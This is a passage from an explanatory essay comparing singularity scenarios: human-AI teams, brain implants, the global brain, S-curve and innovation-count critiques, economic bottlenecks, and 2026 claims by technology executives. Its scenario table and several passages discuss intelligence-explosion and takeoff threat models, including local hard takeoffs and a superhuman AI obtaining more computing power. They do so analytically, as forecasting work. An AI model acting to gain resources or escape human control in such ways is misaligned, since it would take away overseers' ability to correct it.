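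*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that had measured people, AI and human-AI teams on the same task. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better. Teams usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work.

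| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Simulated chess, members of similar strength | 40% | 35% | 54% | +14 | +14 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Diagnosis by doctors with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 |

The bird and hotel figures come from experiments in the meta-analysis. People who were good at identifying birds were probably also good at noticing when the AI was wrong, while people who could barely recognise a fake hotel review had little basis for overruling the AI.

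The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues covered date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most people had used a capable language model. Ethan Goh at Stanford led the 2024 trial of 50 American doctors that produced the diagnosis result. In a larger trial, which Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published in 2026, language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of medical cases. Members of the public using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion. Better models would not necessarily fix this, because these models already did well on their own.

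AI research is the most important case in which human-computer teams still seem to do better than either people or computers alone. Anthropic's models made its staff considerably more productive in 2026, but could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on their own. Chess was in a similar position around 2005. Teams there kept their advantage for perhaps ten or fifteen years after computers overtook the best players, but the models used in research are improving much faster than chess programs did. Because the goal in chess is fixed, people may keep a useful role for longer in work where the goal itself is in dispute.

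### Brain implants

A closer connection might make the human partner more useful. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second from the brain would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

Patients have benefited from implants that transmit far less than 100 bits per second. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with the paralysing disease ALS could speak through a computer using an implant with 256 electrodes. The system got 97.5% of the words right, and he spoke at about 32 words a minute. At roughly five bits per English word, that is 2.7 bits per second, compared with about 13 for ordinary speech. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's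 company Neuralink, moved a cursor at 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. As of 2026, people with paralysis can use implants to type, talk, play games and control robotic arms, mostly in clinical trials.

All of these devices restore something the patient has lost. The brain of a man with ALS still produces the commands for speech, and researchers can train software to recognise them by asking him to try to say given sentences. A healthy person's mouth already carries out the same commands five times as fast. To make someone better at reasoning, an implant would have to send useful information into the brain as well as read it out, and nobody knows what pattern of signals would correspond to understanding a proof, for example. The risk of surgery is also much easier to justify for someone who cannot speak than for a healthy person who can use a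 phone instead.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology make the more basic objection that a faster connection to a computer won't help if thought itself is slow. They estimated in 2024 that people act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a fast video game, although their senses take in around a billion. They suggested that Musk could just as well use a telephone. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported a result that seems to support this. It got more than 200 bits per second from implants in sheep, by identifying sounds the animals were hearing, so electrodes can already carry more than a person appears able to express.

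The best reply is that 10 bits per second measures the choices people express, not the thinking behind them. Choosing one of 30 legal chess moves conveys about five bits, however much thought went into it. An implant that took part in that thinking, as the two halves of the brain work together, could improve the choice without increasing the number of bits needed to communicate it. The idea could therefore work in principle, but the engineering would be far harder. Vinge thought that adding to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly more difficult than replacing one, and suggested growing the connections in animal embryos while the brain was still forming. Kurzweil's nanobots are another proposed solution to this problem.

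The slow channel matters less if the machine does most of the thinking and a person only steers it. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) repeats the science-fiction writer David Brin's suggestion that computers could provide the processing power and people the desires and goals. Ten bits per second is plenty for choosing among a few plans, but the person must be able to tell which plan is best, and that ability failed in chess.

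In 1993 Vinge worried that intelligence amplification would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has made people deadly competitors. By 2010 he thought amplification might be safer if it came gradually.

### Metaman, the global brain and Digital Gaia

The network scenarios don't require any individual to become more intelligent. The biophysicist Gregory Stock argued in his 1993 book *Metaman* that humanity and its machines already form a single organism, with trade as its circulation and telecommunications as its nervous system. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, expected the internet to develop into a global brain. Its links would strengthen with use, somewhat as connections between neurons do, so the network would learn from its users.

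Sandberg classes this as a metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as single cells once did in the first animals. The parts specialise and come to depend on the whole. Heylighen thought that the process speeds itself up, because people leave solutions where others can find them (in a book, a tool or a web page), and some of those solutions make it easier to share the next. He compared it to a model of population N and technology T:

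dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

As in Kremer's model, more people improve technology faster, and better technology supports more people. Here, technology at level T can support a population of up to bT. If the population N stays close to that limit, then N ≈ bT and dT/dt ≈ bcT², which is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity. Population no longer follows such a curve, but Heylighen replied that parents now have fewer children and invest more in each, so technology can keep accelerating. That is possible, but it means population figures are no longer evidence for the model.

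The transition to a global brain would probably look gradual to the people in it, even if it were modelled by an equation that reaches infinity. A global brain consists largely of people, firms and laws, which change at human speed, and no single project would complete it. In the mailing-list discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge expected Metaman to bring "probably a very 'gentle' take off". He recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference saying that this kind of singularity had happened centuries ago.

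Another participant, Damien Sullivan, defended that view, arguing that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one, so markets and firms already do things too complicated for any individual mind. If a network has "woken up" once it can solve problems that no member could solve alone, this happened long ago and the term describes nothing new.

A stricter test would require the network as a whole to pursue and revise goals that nobody inside it has chosen, and to produce new ideas faster than its best members could follow. A stock market does not clearly meet either requirement. It combines information that no single trader has, but a trader has to investigate why a price is wrong. Large networks of people may never meet the second requirement, because their members would have to understand each step well enough to contribute the next.

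Digital Gaia, Vinge's later version, depends much less on people. He used the name for a world with networked sensors, processors and moving parts in almost every object, including the human body. It would take decades to build, but the devices would form a hardware overhang, and new software could reach all of them within hours. This is presumably why, in 1998, he rated a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution" the most likely scenario, followed by no singularity at all, with amplification and Metaman tied for third. By 2010 he called Digital Gaia a clear and credible path.

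Billions of these devices now exist, but most are simple and send their data elsewhere. The most capable AI runs in large data centres owned by a few companies, which is almost the opposite of intelligence spread through everyday objects.

### Teams of AI agents

Most large teams of AI agents belong with Good's intelligence explosion and automated AI research, because one company runs many copies of one model on its own chips, and the team would keep working if the people left. Its speed depends on software and chips, and it could take off inside one project. Such a team still resembles a network in that its agents divide up work, exchange messages and can produce results that no single agent planned.

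Agents with many different owners would come closer to Metaman if they traded and negotiated across the internet for people who set their goals. The transition would then depend on contracts, trust and how quickly people adopted the technology. The same agents could move from one scenario to the other without any technical change if their owners gradually stopped reviewing their work.

The definition of synergy can also be used to test whether a team of agents is more than a faster worker. A team of a hundred agents passes if it outperforms its best member working alone for a hundred times as long. If it doesn't, the team has gained only speed, which Vinge would have called weak superhumanity.

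## Scenarios in which progress levels off

In the 1993 essay that predicted a singularity, Vinge also considered that it might never happen. At the workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than generally believed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. In that case, or if critics such as the philosopher John Searle were right that machines cannot think, Vinge expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complicated for people to design and no machine would be clever enough to take over the work. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

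Hardware did not stall in this way. Clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but that was because faster chips overheated, and manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip.

Vinge later thought software was the more likely obstacle. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he proposed a half-joking law that the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each thousandfold increase in performance would then add the same amount of usefulness. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a possible result, in which large software projects fail so badly that customers stop buying faster chips they cannot use. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before chips reach any physical limit. Research on new materials then stagnates for lack of better computers. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams"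 and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking why the Singularity had not happened.

Machine learning has so far prevented this outcome, because training turns extra computing power into ability without anyone writing the software by hand. The logarithmic law describes training fairly well, since each similar gain has taken several times as much computation as the last. But developers have been willing to pay for that computation, and demand for chips has soared instead of collapsing.

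Vinge described three futures that might follow if progress levelled off. The nuclear standoff of the Cold War could return and end in a catastrophic war. The population could shrink peacefully and everyone could become well off, which he called a golden age. Or civilisation could repeatedly collapse and recover, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

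### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, whose milestone data Kurzweil used, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that apparent exponentials are the early parts of logistic curves, or S-curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated when the slowdown becomes visible. When the matching exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction d, the S-curve has reached d/(1 + d) of its ceiling. A gap of 15%, which most people would notice, appears when the S-curve is at 0.15/1.15, or 13%, of its ceiling, so the ceiling is less than eight times the current level.

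Modis concluded from this calculation and three examples that a trend has at most about fourteenfold growth left once it seriously affects society. The calculation does not support so general a claim, because it gives the height of the ceiling only after the trend has departed from exponential growth. A trend that still looks exponential could have a ceiling a billion times its current level.

Several of his own curves have since failed.

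| Trend | What Modis's curve implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | At most eight times the level of about 2012 | Nvidia's H100 (2022) has 80 billion, about 26 times as many as Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 |
| US output | Slower and slower growth from 2013 | Growth averaged about 2.5% a year to 2024, faster than in the previous decade |
| Internet users outside the US and EU | A ceiling of 33% of the population within ten years | About three quarters of all people were online by 2025 |
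| US oil production | Continuing decline | Output passed its 1970 peak in 2018 |

When S-curve forecasts fail, it is usually because a new S-curve has started. In oil production, for example, fracking started a second curve after the first had nearly finished. Modis recognizes that S-curves can follow one another, but he thinks they add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Even if he is right, the smaller curves are a poor guide to where that ceiling is.

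US output data do not support Kurzweil either. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no acceleration between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Modis's main forecast concerns the pace of change as a whole. He identified 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet, among 302 events listed by scientists and others. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the amount of change is inversely proportional to that time. When he fitted the slope of an S-curve to these amounts, change peaked in the mid-1990s and the next milestones fell in 2033 and 2078. An exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018.

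Modis saw no milestones on the earlier dates and took this as evidence against a singularity. It is weak evidence against Kurzweil's version, because Kurzweil did not predict anything like the outcome of Modis's exponential fit. In that fit, each gap between milestones is slightly less than half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total and change becomes infinite in about 2022.

The S-curve forecast has also changed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he counted AI as a milestone already reached. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates that milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than forecast, and forecasts the next for about 2050.

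The new fit uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. The last four gaps between them are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the main sign of a slowdown is that one gap did not shrink. If Modis had dated AI to the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks, the last gap would be 17 years. The peak has also moved from the mid-1990s to the arrival of AI. One would expect the peak to move forward over time if the compilers of such lists favour recent events.

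In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev reaches a similar conclusion from a different curve. He fits the history of life and technology with a function that becomes infinite in about 2027, and interprets that date as the point after which change slows down. Sandberg lists such a turning point as a separate meaning of "singularity".

### Huebner's count of innovations

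Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, put the peak more than a century earlier. Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005) reports that Huebner measured innovation relative to population, using a list of 7,200 significant innovations since the Dark Ages and US patents from 1790 to 1999. His paper, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), dates the peak to 1873. It estimates that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. According to Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Huebner found seven important developments per billion people per year, the same rate as in 1600, and expected it to fall to the Dark Ages rate in 2024.

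The rate per person is a misleading measure of progress. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person meant about 45 important developments a year in 2005, compared with four in 1600. The total matters more because everybody can use an invention. Historians also need time to recognise which recent inventions are important, so any list of important developments undercounts recent ones.

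More recent patent data count against Huebner's argument. Patents per person peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Americans received about 167,000 patents in 2019, roughly 70% more per person than in 1999 and well above the 1915 peak. Changes in patent law and company strategy may explain some of this rise, but they could also explain some of the earlier fall.

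Checking the forecast for 2024 would require a newer list of innovations. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) compiled one from Wikipedia articles, using language models to record when and where each innovation happened. Researchers could use it to repeat Huebner's count, though Wikipedia's editors have their own biases. Huebner and Modis both worked from lists of important events, but their peaks are more than a century apart, which suggests that the choice of list and measure matters more than the shape of the curve.

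*Ultimate Resource Peaking* gives a better reason to expect a slowdown. The world is producing fewer potential innovators, and researchers are getting older and taking longer to learn what is already known. These trends are real, but AI could reverse them, because AI researchers could be copied without having to be trained again.

### One slow task

Even if technology keeps improving, the economy may not grow much faster. Suppose 100 people make a product, and ten of them do a task no machine can do. Machines then take over the other 90 jobs at no cost, and all 90 people move to the remaining task. Output rises tenfold because 100 people now do what ten did before, but better machines cannot raise it further.

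More generally, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, and people move to wherever they are needed, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of work automated | Machines 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

This is Thorstad's bottleneck applied to a whole economy. It limits how high output can rise, but not how fast. A tenfold rise over 30 years would mean growth of 8% a year, several times the normal rate in the United States. The limit also rises steeply as machines take over the last tasks, and disappears if they can do everything.

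The example assumes that the product needs every task in fixed proportions. Output can rise further if customers accept less human work in the product, but it does not rise at all if the displaced workers cannot learn the remaining task.

*AI anxiety*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, names health care and education as sectors that could hold back growth because they rely on human time. Slowly improving goods have a similar effect in Nordhaus's model. The essay also cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who points out that people may choose to work less as they get richer, so their lives improve more than output does.

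### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economy will take a long time to absorb AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity, which raised productivity substantially only after factory owners had redesigned their factories. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and expect the whole process to take decades. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a guide to the essay later in 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

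Narayanan and Kapoor also thought AI could go far beyond trained people with good tools in only a few kinds of thinking. Mathematics has turned out to be one of them. This weakens their case against superintelligence but not their argument about adoption, because success in mathematics does not lead institutions such as hospitals to reorganise.

### Quiggin's argument from demand

The economist John Quiggin asks how much computing people will want to buy as it gets cheaper. In October 2026 he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). When he wrote the review, computing was improving quickly, while transport and much else had hardly changed. He could have downloaded many other books in minutes, but the publisher's copy of Kurzweil's took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's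 time.

*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, November 2026) expresses the argument through the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is exactly 1, halving the price doubles purchases and leaves spending unchanged. If it is 1.2, spending quadruples after ten halvings, and if it is 0.8, spending falls to a quarter. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. Nordhaus's test of spending shares concerns the same question.

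Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. Without such agents, he expects AI to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, while investors lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In November he thought this second outcome slightly more plausible. He linked to evidence that spending on AI had flattened, but added that nobody could be sure.

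The past elasticity is a weak guide to future demand because it describes demand for computers that help people with parts of their work. If a machine could do a whole job, firms could pay for it with money they now spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on computing.

### Ordinary figures in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. Some of this growth came from building data centres, which counts as output whether or not the AI inside them proves useful. Output per hour is a better test of AI's effect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it had risen 2.1% in a year, matching the average since 1947 and somewhat above the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (2026), Quiggin sees in AI the pattern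 Robert Solow described in 1987, when he remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Quiggin's phrase "very little productivity growth" is a bit too strong, but there has been no break in the trend.

Most firms have barely started to use AI. *AI anxiety* puts adoption at fewer than one in five US business establishments. *The pause before the gale* quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that about 10% of firms used AI regularly in late 2025. Early adopters have to pay for new data systems and training before they see any benefit, which can lower measured productivity for a time.

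A 2024 calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu illustrates how impressive AI can have a small effect on the economy. He estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for 4.6% of all tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or the 0.07 percentage points a year that *AI's phony war?* cites. A model ten times as capable would not change this result unless firms used it for more tasks or saved more on each. But both of Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of much weaker models. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 15% over ten years, or about 1.4 points a year.

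Productivity figures can therefore look ordinary during very rapid progress in AI, but probably not for long if that progress is going to transform the economy. Morgan Stanley expected AI to add about 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2026 and 2027, including the effect of investment. If the contribution started at 0.4 points in 2026 and doubled every year, it would be 1.6 points in 2028 and 3.2 in 2029. Growth often varies by a point or more from year to year for other reasons, so economists might not be able to identify the change confidently until 2029.

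The figures for 2026 rule out that AI has already replaced a large share of human work, but they are little help in predicting whether it will by 2030. If models could do most office work cheaply by then, and productivity was still growing at 2% a year several years later, that would be strong evidence for bottlenecks and slow adoption. It would be weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion inside one company, because the company might use its best models for its own research instead of selling them.

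## Comparing the scenarios by mechanism, speed and date

People who argue about the singularity often have different events in mind, so several writers have tried to sort the scenarios. Vinge offered an early classification in the 1998 mailing-list discussion by Finney and colleagues. He distinguished three outcomes (no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff) and held that many mechanisms could lead to each. He admitted that betting was foolish, but rated Digital Gaia the most likely scenario, followed by no singularity, which would result if programmers never learned to manage the complexity of large software.

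The ranking omits AI built as a separate machine, although in the same message Vinge gave it a high chance of a hard takeoff. He thought amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive, perhaps through research that had not seemed relevant.

Vinge used the category "no singularity" both for a world that failed to build superhuman minds and for one that built them so gradually that nobody noticed. Hanson's complaint was broader. He had asked everyone to discuss Vinge's version of the singularity because they each had a different one, but he gave up when he decided that Vinge meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". On that reading, Vinge's opinions about the date and speed were not part of the concept.

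### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the arguments, rather than the outcomes, into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise dates |
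| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and intelligence surges to physical limits |

The three core claims can all be true, and they support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky also thought that a school needs premises and a conclusion. He rejected an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, because it gives no reason to care about that moment.

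Sandberg was less strict and listed nine meanings in 2010. Besides the ideas behind the three schools, he included technology that speeds up its own development, the arrival of superintelligence by any route, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the turning point of an S-curve, and infinite progress in a finite time. He thought few people, if any, found the last one plausible.

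The complexity crisis is probably the least familiar of these. Sandberg's example is a 2007 model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in which larger cities produce more per person. A city therefore grows faster and faster until it runs short of resources, and it collapses unless an innovation relaxes the limit. Each innovation starts a faster round of growth, so the city needs the next innovation sooner.

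Sandberg's list helps readers work out what a writer means by "singularity", but it is less useful for telling scenarios apart because many fit several meanings at once. He gave Hanson's growth modes three labels (accelerating change, a new form of organisation and a turning point), and Kurzweil's very different theory shares the first.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared possible routes to superintelligence. He thought AI was the most likely to get there first, followed by whole brain emulation. He also thought genetic enhancement could produce weaker forms of superintelligence and would speed up work on the other routes. He expected little from brain implants, and only gradual gains from better networks and organisations. As of 2026, AI is well ahead. Whether emulation or genetic enhancement is second is harder to judge, since companies already sell embryo selection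 but nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm.

None of these schemes separates the speed of a transition from its cause. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, explains why the two need separating. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human developers might produce a sudden leap before AI starts improving itself. The site adds that AI alignment researchers have largely stopped using the word "singularity".

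### The scenarios side by side

The table has separate columns for speed and cause. In the cause column, "cause" means that superhuman intelligence drives the change, and "result" means that something else produces it.

| Scenario | What feeds back on what | Slowest step | Superhuman intelligence | Local or global | Speed | Date (year of forecast) | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
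| Computers match the brain (Moravec) | Little feedback at first; cheaper computers allow better programs | Falling hardware prices | Result | Global | Decades | Before 2030 (1998) | No human-level AI long after hardware parity |
| Accelerating returns and merger (Kurzweil) | Better technology helps to build, and attracts money for, still better technology | Connecting brains to computers | Result | Global | 16 years | Human-level AI in 2029 (1999); merger in 2045 (2005) | No links between brains and the cloud by 2040 |
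| Uploads (Hanson) | Uploads build computers that run more uploads | Modelling brain cells, then building factories | Cause, but only weakly superhuman | Global | Economy doubles about monthly | Within about a century (2016) | Human-level AI arrives first |
| Curves fitted to history (von Foerster, Johansen and Sornette, Roodman) | More people or output bring more ideas, and the reverse | Not specified | Not required | Global | Ever faster | 2026 (1960); 2052 (2001); 2047 (2020) | Growth stays steady as the economy gets larger |
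| New growth mode (Hanson) | A larger economy may make a faster mode possible | Not specified | Possible cause | Global | Economy doubles in weeks | Within about a century (2000) | No jump in growth by 2100 |
| Self-improving AI (Good, Yudkowsky, Chalmers) | AI designs better AI | Finding the next improvement | Cause | Local, for Yudkowsky | Hours or weeks (Yudkowsky); up to decades (Chalmers) | By 2000 (Good, 1965); 2021 (Yudkowsky, 1996); human-level AI probably by 2100 (Chalmers, 2010) | AI that can do AI theory improves at only a moderate pace |
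| Automated AI research (Davidson, Kokotajlo) | AI researchers improve software, then chips and factories, which run more AI researchers | Experiments and training, then building factories | Result, then cause | Local for software, global for factories | Months to years | Early 2040s (Davidson, 2023); 2027 (Kokotajlo, 2026) | Progress slows after AI takes over the research |
| Genetic enhancement (Shulman and Bostrom) | More intelligent people improve the genetics | Children growing up | Result, then cause | Depends on who has access | Decades | None | Adults selected as embryos show little of the predicted gain |
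| Human-computer teams and implants (Vinge) | People with better tools make better tools | The human partner | Result, then cause | Either | Slow, then perhaps explosive | 2005–2030 (1993) | AI alone does better than the teams |
| Global brain (Stock, Heylighen) | Shared solutions help people to find and share more | People, firms and laws | Result | Global | Gradual | None | The network never outpaces its best members |
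| Digital Gaia (Vinge) | New software uses billions of devices already in place | Installing the devices | Cause | Global | Hours | None of its own | The most capable AI stays in data centres |
| Levelling off (Modis, Huebner) | Each gain makes the next one harder | Whatever improves least | Never arrives, or changes little | Global | Slowing | Innovation at 95% of its limit by 2038 (Huebner, 2005) | Growth accelerates for many years |

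Past data are more useful for judging scenarios in which superhuman intelligence results from accelerating progress than those in which it causes the acceleration. Moravec and Kurzweil expected existing trends to lead to superhuman machines if they continued, so anyone can compare those trends with their forecasts each year. If superhuman intelligence starts the acceleration, earlier trends contain little information about what follows. Sandberg notes that long-run data on population or milestones can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion.

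Superhuman intelligence could arrive without accelerating progress. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine ability rises by the same amount each year until it passes the human level. People might still be surprised, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. This could be a singularity in Vinge's sense, even without a feedback loop.

Several of the dates fall close together, but they refer to different things. Kurzweil's 2045 is for a merger of people with AI, Roodman's 2047 is for infinite output in an equation, and Johansen and Sornette's 2052 is for a break in population and economic growth. Sandberg also mentions a calculation by the astronomer Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, which predicted ever more frequent shifts in human thinking, converging on 2053. It is unsurprising that some dates agree when there are so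 many ways to choose the data and the formula.

The forecasts differ more in how far ahead they look. Good allowed 35 years for his intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky allowed 25 in his first essay, and Kurzweil allowed 40 for the merger. When Kokotajlo reaffirmed his forecast in November 2026, he allowed little more than a year. Such a short-range forecast is much easier to test, although one that misses by a year or two may still be right about the mechanism.

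### Rivals, sequences and different meanings

Yudkowsky illustrates a conflict between strong claims with a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of AI smarter than humans. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, the forecast is far too slow, because such AI would redesign its own hardware and progress would no longer depend on the speed of human engineers. Nobody can make such a forecast on the strong event-horizon view. Both objections apply to Kurzweil's fitted curve, because it continues into the twenty-second century and does not change when machines overtake people.

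The conflict between the explosion and the event horizon is less serious. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally strong player could predict. But a weak player could still predict that Deep Blue would win. Similarly, someone might reasonably expect a superhuman AI to obtain more computing power without knowing how.

Scenarios also exclude each other when they differ on who takes part. If one project passes everyone else within weeks, there would be no gradual trade in improvements, as in Hanson's scenario, and no global brain made of people and firms. However, a local takeoff could follow a global one if AI spread through the economy for years before one company found a method that its rivals could not copy in time.

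If uploads came first, AI would probably follow quickly and end Hanson's upload economy. If AI came first, as now seems far more likely, it could finish the neuroscience that uploading requires. Uploads would then matter mainly to people who wanted to be copied or to live longer. Genetic enhancement could come before AI only if AI development paused for decades.

Growth could explode and then level off. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion, doubling that volume would take another 260 years, and the next doubling would take longer still. Any growth that needs matter and energy must therefore slow down eventually, though it is less clear that knowledge has a limit. Modis and Yudkowsky can agree that growth ends but disagree about whether the ceiling is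 a few times or trillions of times the present level.

Some apparent disagreements are only about what "singularity" means. Good, Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil and Modis could agree about every event and still give five different dates. Suppose that AI takes over AI research in 2028, which would begin Good's explosion. In 2030 AI out-thinks the best humans, which would be Vinge's singularity. World output starts doubling every month in 2036, and Hanson would date his new growth mode to that year. Most people connect their brains to AI in 2045, so Kurzweil would still say 2045. The pace of change peaks in 2060, which would be the turning point that Modis looks for.

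### The word in 2026

In 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk said so in January and again in July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe wrote to investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", according to Jeremy Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026).

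Others used the word more carefully. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, adds that Hassabis saw current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, but The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". Huang's statements are compatible because AI could match people without setting off runaway progress.

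In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "Singularity". He considered several definitions and found that none had been met, because people can still switch AI off, can still see some way into the future, and have not merged with machines. The claim that the Singularity has been reached is easier to reject than the claim that the process has begun, because almost any progress can count as a beginning.

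Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Shivam quotes, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, because Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but thought current systems could not keep learning. He compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. He also warned that people might not notice the crossing, just as someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special at its edge.

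Musk returned to the subject on 22 November, two days after the announcement that a mathematician and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, writing that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He concluded that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

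LeCun's examples are good evidence against the claim that AI now surpasses people in general. They don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because an AI that cannot drive could still be excellent at AI research. The Riemann proof doesn't establish an intelligence explosion, since proving a theorem is a different task from designing a better AI.

### Four questions for a new claim

Readers can usually classify a claim about the singularity by asking what improves, what improves it, what limits the pace, and what the writer predicts by when. The second question is the most useful because its answer shows whether there is a feedback loop. A runaway is at least possible if the thing that improves also does the improving, but if people do all of it, the claim is an extrapolation like Moravec's. The limit suggests how fast and how local the change could be, and the dated prediction matters because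 there is little to test without one.

Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that the number of companies formed through its Atlas service had more than doubled. AI tools probably explain much of this, since US figures show a 20% rise in one-person firms while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. The figures don't show that the new firms are improving AI. They are evidence that people find AI useful, which we would expect under every scenario in the table except perhaps levelling off.

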